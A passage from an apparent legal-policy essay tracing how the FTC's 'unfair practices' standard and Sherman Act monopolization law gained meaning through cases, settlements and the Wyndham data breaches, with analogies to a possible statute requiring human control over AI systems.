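The Court was explaining the FTC Act, not ruling on its constitutionality, so its approval carries less weight than a direct holding. Still, *Regulating Beyond the Rule of Reason* argues that the FTC's task was acceptable in 1935 because it required adjudication, and that industry-wide rules on competition, which don't require it, would probably fail in court today. If that is right, an agency could more safely apply a broad AI statute one case at a time than use it to issue codes, especially codes drafted by AI companies.

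### Consumers enter the statute

The 1914 Act protected consumers only indirectly. In a 1931 case involving the Raladam Company, the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not stop a practice that cheated customers unless it also injured or clearly threatened competition. Congress closed this gap in 1938 with the Wheeler-Lea Act, which added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

The new ban did little at first to clarify "unfair". J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, reports that until 1964 the agency largely ignored the word "or" and called bad conduct "unfair and deceptive" without trying to separate the two. Most of the conduct was dishonest, so the FTC had little need to explain what would make an honest practice unfair.

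Cigarettes forced it to try. In 1964, the year of the Surgeon General's report on smoking, the FTC issued a rule requiring packages and advertisements to warn that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer and other diseases. It listed three things it would consider in deciding whether a practice was unfair:

- whether the practice offended public policy, as found in statutes, the common law or elsewhere;
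- whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous";
- whether it caused substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses.

Schwartz (1977), in *Regulating Unfair Practices Under The FTC Act*, found that the agency mostly did not use these criteria. The agency never explained whether a practice had to meet one of them or all three. It found that smoking caused substantial injury, but it did not identify the public policy that cigarette advertising offended. Congress replaced the cigarette rule with its own law a year after the agency issued it, but left the agency's general authority intact.

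Two rules from 1971 made the standard less clear. In one, the FTC required care labels on clothing because shoppers could suffer "substantial economic injury" without them. In the other, it required octane numbers on gasoline pumps and said drivers were entitled to the information "regardless of the amount of money saved". It did not apply the 1964 criteria in either rule. Businesses could not tell from these rules whether the FTC had to show a serious loss.

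The next year the Supreme Court considered an FTC order against Sperry & Hutchinson, a company that issued trading stamps. Herrine explains in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* that the Court agreed the FTC could act "like a court of equity" and protect consumers from practices that did not harm competition. But the Court ruled against the FTC on the order itself, because the agency had based it on harm to competition and could not switch to a different reason on appeal. The Court quoted the 1964 criteria in a footnote, with apparent approval. Many states later turned them into a legal test, although the Court had not needed them to decide the case and had not explained how they fitted together.

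### The fight over children's television

Meanwhile, the FTC's powers were growing. In 1973, a federal appeals court upheld its authority to make rules for whole industries. Congress confirmed that authority in a 1975 law, which also let the agency ask courts to order refunds and damages. In 1914, Congress had paired a vague term with case-by-case orders and mild remedies, but now the FTC could apply the same vague term to an entire industry with one rule.

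Schwartz warned in 1977 that leaving "unfair" undefined would invite courts to overturn the agency's rules and Congress to limit its power, which Congress did within three years.

In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising to children. As Herrine describes it, the proposal would have banned all advertisements aimed at children under eight, banned advertisements aimed at older children for sugary foods linked to tooth decay, and required disclosures or counter-advertising for other sugary foods. Congress had encouraged the agency to take up the subject. But makers of cereal, candy and toys joined broadcasters in a campaign against the proposal, and the *Washington Post*, which had earlier urged the FTC to do more, accused it of becoming a "national nanny".

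Congress also turned against the FTC. It let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980, permanently barred the agency from using unfairness to justify the proposed children's advertising rule, and suspended the use of unfairness in new advertising rules. Some members wanted to abolish the unfairness power altogether. The FTC dropped the children's advertising proposal in 1981.

Beales and Herrine draw opposite lessons from this dispute. Beales says the FTC's rules in the 1970s often rested on commissioners' personal values and ignored what consumers would lose. His best example is a proposal to make advertisers of over-the-counter drugs use the exact terms the Food and Drug Administration required on labels, even if other words were equally truthful. The FTC treated the label terms as public policy and did not ask whether different wording hurt anyone. Beales is less careful about the children's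 proposal, which he describes as a ban on all advertising to children. Herrine replies that the agency's work was generally popular and that an unusually well-organized business lobby changed the politics. Yet he reports that the vagueness of "unfair" became one of the lobby's main arguments, which is close to what Schwartz had predicted.

### The 1980 letter

Two senators asked the FTC in June 1980 to explain its unfairness power. All five commissioners signed the reply in December. This statement was only guidance, but it narrowed "unfair" in three ways.

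The commissioners made unjustified consumer injury the main test of unfairness. The injury had to be substantial, not reasonably avoidable by consumers, and not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Trivial and speculative harms did not count, and offence and emotional distress ordinarily did not either.

They also limited the role of public policy, which would usually serve as evidence of whether a practice caused harm. It could settle a case by itself only if the policy was clear, widely shared and written down in formal sources such as statutes or court decisions, rather than inferred from a general sense of national values. In a 1982 letter to two other senators, the FTC went further and said that public policy was not an independent basis for finding a practice unfair.

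Finally, the commissioners stopped considering whether conduct was immoral or unscrupulous. They explained that such conduct almost always also injured consumers or violated public policy, and that the agency had never relied on immorality alone.

The commissioners drew their examples from old cases. In one, furnace salesmen took a customer's furnace apart for "inspection" and refused to reassemble it until the customer agreed to buy services or parts. This example is probably more useful to a business than the word "oppressive", because it shows what the seller did and how that kept the customer from shopping around.

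The FTC then applied the test in formal cases. In 1984 it ruled on tractors made by International Harvester, the company whose Kentucky conviction the Supreme Court had overturned 70 years earlier. Fuel could spray from the tank and explode. The accident rate was below 0.001 percent, and the FTC found that the company's silence was not deceptive. But it found the silence unfair because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost very little, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger.

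Two years later the agency ruled against Orkin, a pest control company that had promised lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost only about $7 a year, but Orkin collected more than $7.5 million. The test could also stop the agency from acting. When the FTC wrote rules on consumer credit in 1984, it considered banning contract terms that made borrowers pay a lender's legal fees, but decided that a ban would harm consumers and competition more than it helped them.

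### The test in 15 U.S.C. 45(n)

Congress added the unfairness test to the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. § 45(n). The FTC may declare an act or practice unfair only if it meets all three parts of the test.

The practice must cause **substantial injury** to consumers or be likely to cause it, so the agency does not have to wait for the harm to happen. The injury is usually financial, but risks to health and safety also count. A small loss to each of many people can be enough, as in Orkin's case.

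The injury must be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided themselves. The commissioners noted in 1980 that a person could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product, but that few people could afford to. Beales argues that this requirement keeps the FTC from overruling informed choices. People who buy fast food, for example, generally know what they are getting, even if someone else thinks it does more harm than good.

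The injury must **not be outweighed by benefits** that the practice brings to consumers or competition. Officials also consider the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and lost innovation. Weighing benefits is the main difference between unfairness and deception. The FTC does not have to do it in deception cases because a material falsehood rarely has any benefits.

Congress allowed the FTC to consider established public policies along with all other evidence, but said they may not be "a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. The agency can therefore cite a statute to support its case, but it still has to show injury.

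Suppose a company rents water heaters to 200,000 households. It adds a $4-a-month repair plan to every bill without asking and labels the charge "service adjustment". If 150,000 of those households would have refused the plan, each loses $48 a year, and together they lose $7.2 million. That is a substantial injury even though no household loses much. It is hard to avoid because the label hides what the charge is for.

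The practice also has benefits. The unwilling households receive repairs worth an average of $12 each, or $1.8 million in total. The other 50,000 households wanted the plan and save $250,000 worth of time by not having to sign up. The company spends $500,000 less on selling the plan and passes the saving on through lower rents. These benefits total $2.55 million, well below the $7.2 million injury, so the practice is unfair.

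If the company had named the plan, stated its price and enrolled only households that ticked a box, customers could have avoided the charge and the case would fail, whatever the totals. If the heaters broke so often that the repairs were worth $60 to each unwilling household, the benefits would reach $9.75 million. The practice would then pass the unfairness test even though nobody had agreed to it. The FTC could still challenge the misleading label as deceptive. It could also cite a state law against billing for services that customers did not order as evidence that such charges do harm, but it could not rely mainly on that law instead of weighing the harm against the benefits.

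Real cases rarely have such clear figures. Beales concedes that injuries and benefits can be hard to compare, for instance when one is a safety risk and the other is money. Applying the test still takes judgment, but a company can learn from it which facts matter and can often collect them before it acts.

The test covers only "acts or practices". The older ban on unfair methods of competition still has no statutory definition, and Averitt was drafting a possible one for the FTC in 2024.

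### Did the standard mature, or did Congress rescue it?

The commissioners described their test as the result of "an evolutionary process", and good evidence supports this. The decision in *Keppel* had already depended on customers being unable to protect themselves, and the furnace case was almost 20 years old by 1980. In a 1979 rule on home insulation, the FTC had asked how much consumers lost when sellers withheld information and how little disclosure would cost. On this reading, the agency and the courts collected examples until they could see what the examples had in common.

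The timing suggests a less flattering account. The FTC waited 16 years after the cigarette rule to explain its three criteria, and did so only when Congress was threatening to take away its power over unfair practices. Herrine writes that the agency issued the statement to prevent that. Decided cases supplied most of the test's content, but political pressure seems to have made officials turn it into a rule that businesses could use.

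The FTC had won unfairness cases such as *Keppel* long before Congress set a clear test in 1994, and the test did not make the agency bolder. Beales says the agency showed "extreme reluctance" to use unfairness after 1994, sometimes stretching deception to cover conduct that was harmful rather than deceptive. Herrine finds almost no cases in the 1990s that relied on unfairness alone. The agency began to use unfairness more often around 2000, and later applied it to companies with poor data security.

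Herrine's *The Folklore of Unfairness* (2021) also challenges the usual story that the FTC tried a broad version of unfairness in the 1970s and that it failed. He argues that officials appointed under President Reagan gave the new test a narrow, market-centred reading that its words do not require. The words probably do allow a broader reading, because a phrase such as "substantial injury" is open to interpretation. The 1994 amendment therefore narrowed the questions in dispute but did not settle them.

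Drafters of a law on human control could include a test from the start and spare companies the long wait for one, but they could not simply copy the FTC's. In the earlier example, a bank's staff gradually lose the ability to overrule its loan-ranking system. Applicants can hardly avoid the system, and a significant risk of concrete harm can count as substantial injury. But officials would have to identify that harm and weigh it against the immediate benefit to customers of faster and cheaper loans. If officials examined each small loss of control separately, they might approve every one.

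## 1945 to 2025: how courts defined monopolization

Congress has never adopted a test for "monopolize", as it did for "unfair" after an agency wrote one. Federal prosecutors can sue under section 2 of the Sherman Act, but they cannot issue binding rules about what the section means. They published their most ambitious guidance, a long report on the conduct of single companies, in September 2008, and the next administration withdrew it in May 2009. Judges instead worked out what the word means, mostly in civil cases, and did not organize their answers into a clear sequence of questions until 2001.

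### When a monopoly becomes illegal

In 1937 the government sued the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, the only American producer of new aluminum. So many Supreme Court justices were disqualified from hearing the case that an appeals court in New York made the final decision in 1945. Judge Learned Hand first asked whether Alcoa had a monopoly, which depended on which aluminum he counted as part of the market. Alcoa had over 90 percent of the market for new aluminum, including the metal it made into its own products. Adding recycled metal cut its share to about 64 percent, and also leaving out the metal Alcoa used itself cut it to 33. Hand chose the first figure. He thought 90 percent was enough for a monopoly, doubted that 64 was and was certain that 33 was not.

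Hand accepted that a company might outlast its rivals through skill and foresight, and he wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". He still ruled against Alcoa, largely because it had kept building capacity before demand arrived, so that newcomers found the market already supplied. The ruling gave businesses poor guidance, since a manager who builds a smelter because he expects more orders is showing the foresight that Hand praised.

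In *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), the Supreme Court defined monopolization by two elements. A company must have monopoly power in a relevant market, and it must have gained or kept that power willfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident. Grinnell was an easy case because the company and its affiliates had 87 percent of the market for alarm services connected to a staffed central station, and had gained that share partly by buying competitors and dividing up territories. In harder cases, the word "willfully" was not enough to separate illegal conduct from ordinary competition, since every company wants its competitors' customers.

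One hard question was whether a monopolist ever has to cooperate with a rival. Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and its rival Highlands owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket and split the revenue according to where people skied. In 1978 Aspen Skiing demanded that Highlands accept a fixed 12.5 percent, less than it had been earning, and ended the ticket when Highlands refused. Aspen Skiing then would not sell Highlands lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of Aspen's skiers fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent in four years. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands because the jury could reasonably conclude that Aspen Skiing had given up revenue to weaken its rival.

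The Court limited that ruling in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and a New York law firm that was a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon filled competitors' orders badly. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that monopoly power is lawful "unless it is accompanied by an element of anticompetitive conduct". He placed the Aspen case "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. Verizon had never shared its network by choice, so its reluctance revealed little about its motives, and regulators were already supervising it. A cautious company can draw a workable rule from the two cases: it rarely has to help a rival, but it should not end profitable cooperation when its only gain is harm to the rival.

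### The steps in the Microsoft case

By the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 95 percent of the relevant personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened that position, because programmers could write software to run on the browser instead of on Windows. The government accused Microsoft of using contracts and product design to keep Netscape away from users. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set out an order of proof for such cases:

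1. The plaintiff shows that the company has monopoly power and that its conduct harmed competition, not merely one competitor.
2. The company may offer a justification, such as lower costs or a better product.
3. The plaintiff may rebut the justification, for instance by showing that it is a pretext.
4. If the justification stands, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

The court used these steps to separate good claims from bad ones within a single case. Microsoft had made internet access providers promote its own browser and limit their distribution of Netscape's. Its only explanation was that it wanted programmers to keep writing for Windows, which the judges treated as a wish to preserve its monopoly. In some situations Windows also opened Microsoft's browser when the user had chosen another one. Microsoft gave technical reasons for this, the government did not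 rebut them, and the court found no violation.

### Google's place in Apple's browser

The Google search case shows how a court applies these steps to one contract term. The government and a group of states sued in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken section 2. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) is the winning side's account, but it quotes the judge's findings at length.

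Google first licensed its search engine to Apple without asking for exclusivity. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only preset search engine in Apple's Safari browser. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose a different default and still be paid, but Google refused. By 2022 the payments had reached $20 billion a year.

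Mehta first looked for monopoly power. Google had 89 percent of the market for general search in the United States, and a newcomer faced enormous costs. The judge rejected Google's argument that specialized sites such as Expedia also competed with it, because he found that people used those sites alongside a search engine, not in place of one.

Mehta then looked for harm to competition. Google pointed out that Apple could promote other search engines in limited ways and that users could change the default. Mehta followed the Microsoft court in asking how the contract term worked in practice. Users rarely change a default, and many do not know they have one. Google's contracts with Apple, other browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers together covered about half of all American searches.

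Those searches mattered because companies use data on what people type and click to improve their search engines. Google trained one ranking tool on 13 months of user data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect. The money also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

Google then had to justify the term. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes Google's argument that Apple "sensibly chose" the search engine that gave users "the best experience". Google also told Judge Mehta that the contracts helped browsers work out of the box and increased the number of searches. For each claimed benefit, Mehta found either that the evidence did not support it or that Google could have achieved it without exclusivity. He therefore did not have to weigh benefits against harm, which is the least predictable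 of the four steps.

The remedies ruling followed in September 2025, and Mehta entered the final judgment on December 5. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but Apple and others must be free to change the default every year and to set different ones for different versions or browsing modes. Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. Companies that make generative AI products can qualify if they plan to compete in search. Mehta refused to order a sale of the Chrome browser or to ban the payments altogether, partly because a ban might hurt the companies Google pays. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

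Both sides appealed. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* reports that Google opened its May 2026 brief with Hand's sentence about the successful competitor. The government wants the appeals court to revive the payment ban but no longer seeks the Chrome sale. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the parties jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026. The court had not set a date when the government filed its brief on October 21. Google is also disputing the details of the remedies in the trial court, where it accuses the government of demanding more than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

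In its appeal, Google complains about a lack of notice and asks for "clear rules for how businesses can conform their conduct to the law". The U.S. Department of Justice answers that the rule is already clear, since a monopolist "may not lock up the most efficient distribution channels" and so prevent rivals from competing effectively. The rule is less clear than the Department suggests, because the parties needed a ten-week trial to establish which channels were efficient and how far Google had closed them to rivals.

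Even so, Google had better warning than the traders in *Nash*. The Microsoft court had treated contracts for default placement as exclusive in 2001, four years before Google asked Apple for exclusivity, and Google knew its own share of searches. The judge in Google's case also found that the company had trained employees not to create "bad" evidence that regulators might use, which suggests it knew its conduct might draw their attention. The order mainly controls Google's future conduct, although private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages over its past conduct.

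The slowness of the process is harder to defend. The lawsuit came 15 years after the 2005 deal and the ruling four years after that, and Google's lead in user data grew throughout. Delay would cause a similar problem if a bank lost the staff who could overrule its loan-ranking system, since a judgment 19 years later could not easily bring their skills back.

A law on human control of AI could still use antitrust's order of proof. Officials would first have to show that a practice left nobody able to stop or reverse an AI system's decisions. The company could then justify the practice, and officials could reply that the company could have gotten the same benefits while keeping a working override. But the first step would be harder than in antitrust, because human control has no standard measure like the market shares and prices that courts can start from in antitrust cases.

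### Did the meaning settle?

The framework has become more stable. The two elements have lasted since 1966, and Mehta used the 2001 steps with few changes. But judges' views of particular practices have changed a lot, usually because economists persuaded them that a practice could help consumers. Some of the clearest changes came under section 1, which covers agreements.

| Practice | Earlier treatment | Later treatment |
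|---|---|---|
| Building capacity ahead of demand | Counted against Alcoa in 1945 | The FTC dismissed a similar complaint against DuPont in 1980 |
| Very low prices | Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the grocer Safeway in the 1950s | Since 1993, plaintiffs must show prices below cost and a realistic way to recover the losses |
| Selling one product only with another | The Supreme Court was hostile in 1953 | By 2006 the Court said its disapproval had "substantially diminished" |
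| A manufacturer setting minimum resale prices | Automatically illegal from 1911 | Judged case by case since 2007 |
| A manufacturer limiting dealers' territories | Automatically illegal in 1967 | Judged case by case since 1977 |

These changes all made the law more lenient. That may hurt the people the old rules protected, but it rarely leaves defendants without fair notice. A manufacturer that kept following the 1911 rule on resale prices was still safe in 2008.

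A change toward stricter rules is much more dangerous. Sipe gives an example from the Depression. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that competitors who fix prices cannot defend themselves by proving the prices reasonable, but in 1933 it let a group of struggling coal producers sell through a common agency. Oil companies began a joint plan to support gasoline prices in 1935. In 1940 the Court upheld criminal convictions for the plan, saying that reasonableness was irrelevant and that the coal case was different on its facts. An oil executive who read the coal decision in 1935 could easily have concluded that the plan was legal.

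Sipe objects to such shifts in either direction. He sees signs that the efficiency-minded approach behind the lenient rulings is losing influence. If he is right, companies may again need to worry about shifts toward stricter rulings.

### What scienter added

Defendants kept arguing after *Nash* that the laws they were charged under were too vague, and the Court increasingly answered by pointing to their state of mind. *United States v. National Dairy Products Corp.* (1963) involved charges under a related law, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which made it a crime to sell at "unreasonably low prices" for the purpose of destroying competition or eliminating a competitor. Prosecutors said National Dairy had sold milk below cost around Kansas City to drive out smaller dairies. A trial judge dismissed those charges because he found the law's wording too vague.

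The phrase closely resembles the "unreasonable rate or charge" that the Court struck down in 1921, but the Court upheld this law. It read the ban as covering only sales made below cost to destroy competition, without a legitimate commercial reason. Earlier cases had already condemned such sales. The Court also said it could apply a looser test because the law did not affect free speech.

The scienter requirement worked here because it concerned a fact the seller knew. A dairy that sells milk at a loss to drive its rival out of business knows that it is losing money and why. The wartime pricing law had also punished only willful conduct, but a grocer could willfully charge $10.07 for sugar without knowing whether the price was unreasonable.

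*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) brought a similar requirement into criminal cases under the Sherman Act itself. Plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. They said they had to do so to comply with the law on price discrimination, which let a seller cut its price for one customer to match a competitor's offer. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls stabilized prices, the law presumed that the companies had intended that effect.

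The Supreme Court rejected that instruction and agreed that the convictions could not stand. Chief Justice Warren Burger observed that the Act does not precisely identify the conduct it forbids, and that illegal conduct can be hard to tell from ordinary business. A criminal conviction therefore required proof of intent, though it was enough that the defendant knew the conduct would probably harm competition. Civil cases did not require this proof. The Microsoft court likewise said it looked at the effects of conduct and considered intent only where intent helped explain those effects.

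Sipe shares Mannheimer's doubt that scienter can replace clarity, since someone who deliberately drives at 60 miles per hour on a road without signs may still not know that the limit is 50. This criticism is fair for any law that requires a person only to know what he is doing. It is weaker for a law that requires a harmful purpose, because a person with that purpose has some warning that his conduct may be illegal. Under *Gypsum*, which falls between the two, an executive may know that a price call will probably keep prices up and still think the call is legal, but he at least knows of a harm that the Act is meant to prevent. Later courts weakened this protection in price-fixing cases by requiring proof only that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement.

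### The argument that the Act would fail today

In 2018, Sipe concluded that the Sherman Act could not survive a vagueness challenge under modern doctrine. He thinks *Johnson v. United States* (2015) made such challenges easier, because the government can no longer save a vague law just by pointing to some conduct it plainly covers. He also argues that later changes have undercut the Court's older antitrust rulings.

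The traders in *Nash* faced at most a year in prison, but the maximum is now ten. Courts demand more clarity from a statute as its penalties rise, so Sipe thinks that ruling can no longer protect the Act. He reports that the number of people sent to prison each year for antitrust crimes has doubled since the 1990s and that the average sentence has tripled. Britain handled a similar change more carefully by also requiring a more culpable state of mind when it made cartels a crime in 2002.

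The Court's remark in *National Dairy* about free speech has also become harder to defend. In 1982 the justices held that the First Amendment protected a civil-rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. In 1990 they held that lawyers in Washington, D.C., had broken antitrust law by refusing to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Both groups refused to do business to apply pressure, so an organizer could struggle to tell which precedent applied. Sipe adds that antitrust law now applies to businesses whose product is information, such as search engines.

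He also complains that courts have abandoned bright-line rules. They once treated whole categories of agreement as automatically illegal, which was harsh but easy to follow. Courts have since changed the rules on resale prices and dealers' territories, and they now consider market power and business reasons before deciding whether a boycott is automatically illegal. A company may have to go through most of a case-by-case analysis to learn whether a supposedly simple rule applies.

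The point about penalties is probably the strongest of these, because modern courts do apply a stricter test when a defendant can go to prison for years. But it does not refute Holmes, who pointed out that a person can even be put to death for misjudging a matter of degree. The speech problem is real but affects only part of what the Act covers. Google paid Apple for placement, for instance, and the order against that deal does not tell Google how to rank results. The loss of bright lines is mainly a problem for section 1. Section 2 had few bright lines to begin with, and the law of monopolization is more orderly now than it was in 1945.

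### Criminal monopolization returns

In spring 2022, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division announced that federal prosecutors would resume bringing criminal cases under section 2, after almost 50 years without one. When asked for guidance, he said there was "ample case law out there".

In *Can Criminal Enforcement of Section 2 Be Held Void for Vagueness?* (2023), Tennis and Simkins, antitrust lawyers at a private firm, examine how much of that case law would help. They cite a count of 175 criminal cases under section 2 between 1903 and 1977. Most involved agreements that section 1 also prohibited, and only 20 concerned a company acting alone. Prosecutors dropped four of those 20, and eight ended in no-contest pleas, which do little to show where the law's limits are. Four more ended in acquittal or dismissal, one in guilty pleas, and three in convictions at trial. Two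 of the trial convictions were of newspaper companies, in 1940 and 1955, partly for practices that courts now view more favourably.

The first new cases involved conduct similar to familiar crimes. In October 2022 a Montana businessman named Zito pleaded guilty to attempted monopolization after proposing that he and a competitor in highway crack sealing divide territory. Section 1 would have covered the deal if the competitor had accepted. In the other case, *United States v. Martinez*, prosecutors accused a group near the Mexican border of fixing prices and using threats, violence and extortion to control a business that served people taking vehicles to Central America. People can recognize that extorting a competitor is wrong without applying the *Microsoft* steps.

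Tennis and Simkins worry about what prosecutors might charge next. The official had described past prosecutions as involving "flagrant" offences, but section 2 does not distinguish flagrant violations from ordinary ones. If prosecutors charged executives over an exclusive contract like Google's, they would apply a test that judges developed for civil cases, under which a defendant can lose because its business reasons turned out to be weak. Such a test may be tolerable when the court can only order a company to change a contract, but it is much harder to accept when executives could go to prison.

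### Why the Act keeps surviving

Courts have not accepted Sipe's conclusion. Recent defendants have argued that the Act gave them no warning that fixing wages was a crime, because earlier prosecutions had concerned the prices that customers pay. A federal court in Texas rejected this argument in *Jindal* in 2021, and one in Maine rejected a similar argument the next year. The Texas judge said earlier decisions only had to give "reasonable warning" and did not need to match the facts exactly. Prosecutors had also published guidance in 2016 warning employers that agreeing with competitors on pay, or agreeing not to hire each other's workers, was likely illegal. A jury later acquitted Jindal of the antitrust charges.

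Enforcement policy also helps, because federal prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for cartels and other agreements that courts treat as automatically illegal, and bring civil suits over everything else. Sipe objects that this is only a habit, which officials can change, and the 2022 announcement partly proved him right. A statute could remove the objection by setting criminal penalties for a short list of acts and civil orders for the rest.

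The Supreme Court has shown no wish to reopen the question either. *Johnson*, the decision Sipe relies on most, quotes *Nash* with approval. But it also endorses the 1921 ruling that struck down a ban on "unreasonable" prices, so it does not settle which of the two cases a new broad law would resemble. The recent rulings for the government concern only agreements between competitors, where the law is clearest. They leave open whether the civil test for a company acting alone gives enough warning to support a prison sentence.

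## 1998 to 2018: settlements as working law on data security

Judges filled in the meaning of "monopolize" through long trials and appeals, but once companies began collecting personal data online, the FTC filled in "unfair" mostly through settlements. It accused companies one at a time, nearly all of them settled, and lawyers for other companies studied the settlements to work out what the law required. Until 2015, judges rarely had to decide whether the agency was right.

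The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, against the website GeoCities. *The FTC's Crusade Against Data Security Breaches* (Scott, 2014) recounts that the agency accused GeoCities of passing members' personal details to outside companies for uses the members had not agreed to, contrary to its own privacy policy. GeoCities settled and agreed to post a clear notice of what it collected and why. This was a deception case, so the FTC held the company to its own promise. In 2000 the FTC acknowledged that it generally could not make a company adopt a privacy policy, and it asked Congress for more power. New leaders took over the agency in 2001 and chose to enforce the existing law more aggressively instead.

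By 2005 the FTC was also bringing unfairness claims against companies whose data hackers had stolen. Many of these companies had promised their customers nothing about security, so the agency could not accuse them of breaking a promise. It argued instead that their security was so poor that it was an unfair practice. By August 2015 the FTC had brought more than 50 data security cases over broken promises or unfair practices, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), a law firm's client alert.

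### How an investigation becomes a consent order

An FTC investigation usually begins in private. The agency has a small staff and often learns of a problem from news reports or consumer complaints. Staff can demand documents, testimony and written answers. If they conclude that a company broke the law, they draft a complaint and a proposed order, and the company decides whether to fight or negotiate.

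A company that settles with the FTC signs an agreement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it must admit the facts that give the agency authority over it and give up its right to challenge the order in court, but it may state that it is not admitting to any violation. The commissioners then vote on whether to accept the agreement.

If the commissioners accept the agreement, the FTC publishes it with the complaint and an explanation, and anyone may comment for 30 days. The period was 60 days until the FTC's *Rules of Practice Amendments* (1999) halved it to speed up settlements. After reading the comments, the commissioners can withdraw from the agreement or make the order final. In some cases they issue the final order first and read the comments afterwards.

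The company normally has 60 days to report in detail how it is complying. A data security order typically requires a written security program and an outside assessor who checks it every two years. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Hartzog found that more than half of the privacy orders they studied had 20-year terms.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can ask a federal court to penalize a company that breaks an order. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the online Code of Federal Regulations. Each day of a continuing violation can count separately, so a company that ignored one requirement for 100 days could owe $5.3 million. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million for breaking an earlier privacy order. This was the FTC's largest privacy penalty at the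 time, and it equalled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue. For a company that size, 20 years of outside assessments may be a greater burden than the penalty.

### Why companies read orders that do not bind them

A consent order binds only the company that signs it and any successor. The FTC can sometimes seek penalties from another company that knowingly copies a practice the FTC has already condemned, but only if it did so in a litigated decision rather than a settlement (FTC, 2025).

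Privacy lawyers read the settlements anyway. Chris Wolf, who directed the privacy practice at a large law firm, told Solove and Hartzog that he read every order as soon as the FTC issued it. He learned from the complaint what conduct the agency considered illegal, and sometimes from the order what it considered good practice. Toby Levin, an FTC attorney from 1984 to 2005, said the agency could not pursue every offender and used settlements to warn whole industries. If companies missed the warning, the agency might send letters or bring another case.

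Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements work like common law, because the FTC kept them consistent and added detail over time. FTC staff cited earlier complaints and orders in their internal memos, and lawyers for accused companies cited them to the agency. When a law firm questioned the terms of a settlement with Sears, the FTC defended them by citing two earlier orders. Many lawyers had analysed the settlements, yet Solove and Hartzog found hardly any reports of one contradicting another. They also thought that standards that began vague had become "so specific they resemble rules".

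This is good evidence of how lawyers behave, but it is weaker for unfairness than for privacy law as a whole. Of the 154 complaints that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 87 clearly relied on deception and only 46 on unfairness. A company can check for deception by comparing what it does with what it has promised, but it has no such promise to check against when judging whether its security is unfair, so it depends much more on the earlier cases.

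### The case against treating settlements as law

Scott, a law professor in Los Angeles, had complained in an earlier article that the FTC's data security cases were "seemingly filed at random, without any guidelines". He thought other companies could learn little from the complaints and orders about how to avoid becoming the next target. Gus Hurwitz, also a law professor, and Berin Szoka, of the think tank TechFreedom, object to comparing the settlements to common law. A judge makes a common-law rule after hearing both sides argue about the law and the evidence, but no judge tests the FTC's theory in a settlement. The published facts are sparse allegations that the FTC has not had to prove.

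Companies also settle for reasons unrelated to the merits, as Solove and Hartzog acknowledge. A first violation usually carries no fine, so fighting the case can cost more than settling. Settling also lets a company avoid admitting wrongdoing and much of the bad publicity. A company that fights also risks losing and creating a precedent against itself, particularly since courts gave weight to the FTC's reading of its own statute. An innocent company could sensibly settle for these reasons, so a settlement is poor evidence that a company broke the law.

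David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that staff would not bring a close case and that the agency would leave a company alone if its security was arguably reasonable. If so, most of the companies that settled would probably have lost in court. But companies could then learn little from the settlements about close cases, where they most need guidance.

The orders also mix legal duties with good practice. A company that reads an order requiring a competitor to hire an outside assessor cannot tell whether the law requires everyone to hire one. And the agency can change its position, as it later did when it withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

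Settlements are therefore a better guide to what the FTC will challenge than to what a court will find unlawful. That guidance is enough for a lawyer whose client wants to avoid an investigation, but a hotel company was already asking the courts whether it satisfied due process.

### Three breaches at Wyndham

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Its network in Phoenix, Arizona, connected to their computers, which held guests' names, addresses and card numbers. Wyndham challenged the FTC's case before trial, so the judges had to accept the agency's account of what happened next.

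In April 2008 hackers broke into the network of a Phoenix hotel. They guessed logins and passwords until they reached an administrator's account on Wyndham's own network, then took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers again got in through an administrator's account and took the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham did not notice for two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges. It then found the same malicious software that the first attackers had used. Late in 2009 hackers took the card details of another 69,000 customers from 28 hotels. Wyndham learned of it only in January 2010, when a credit card company alerted it to complaints.

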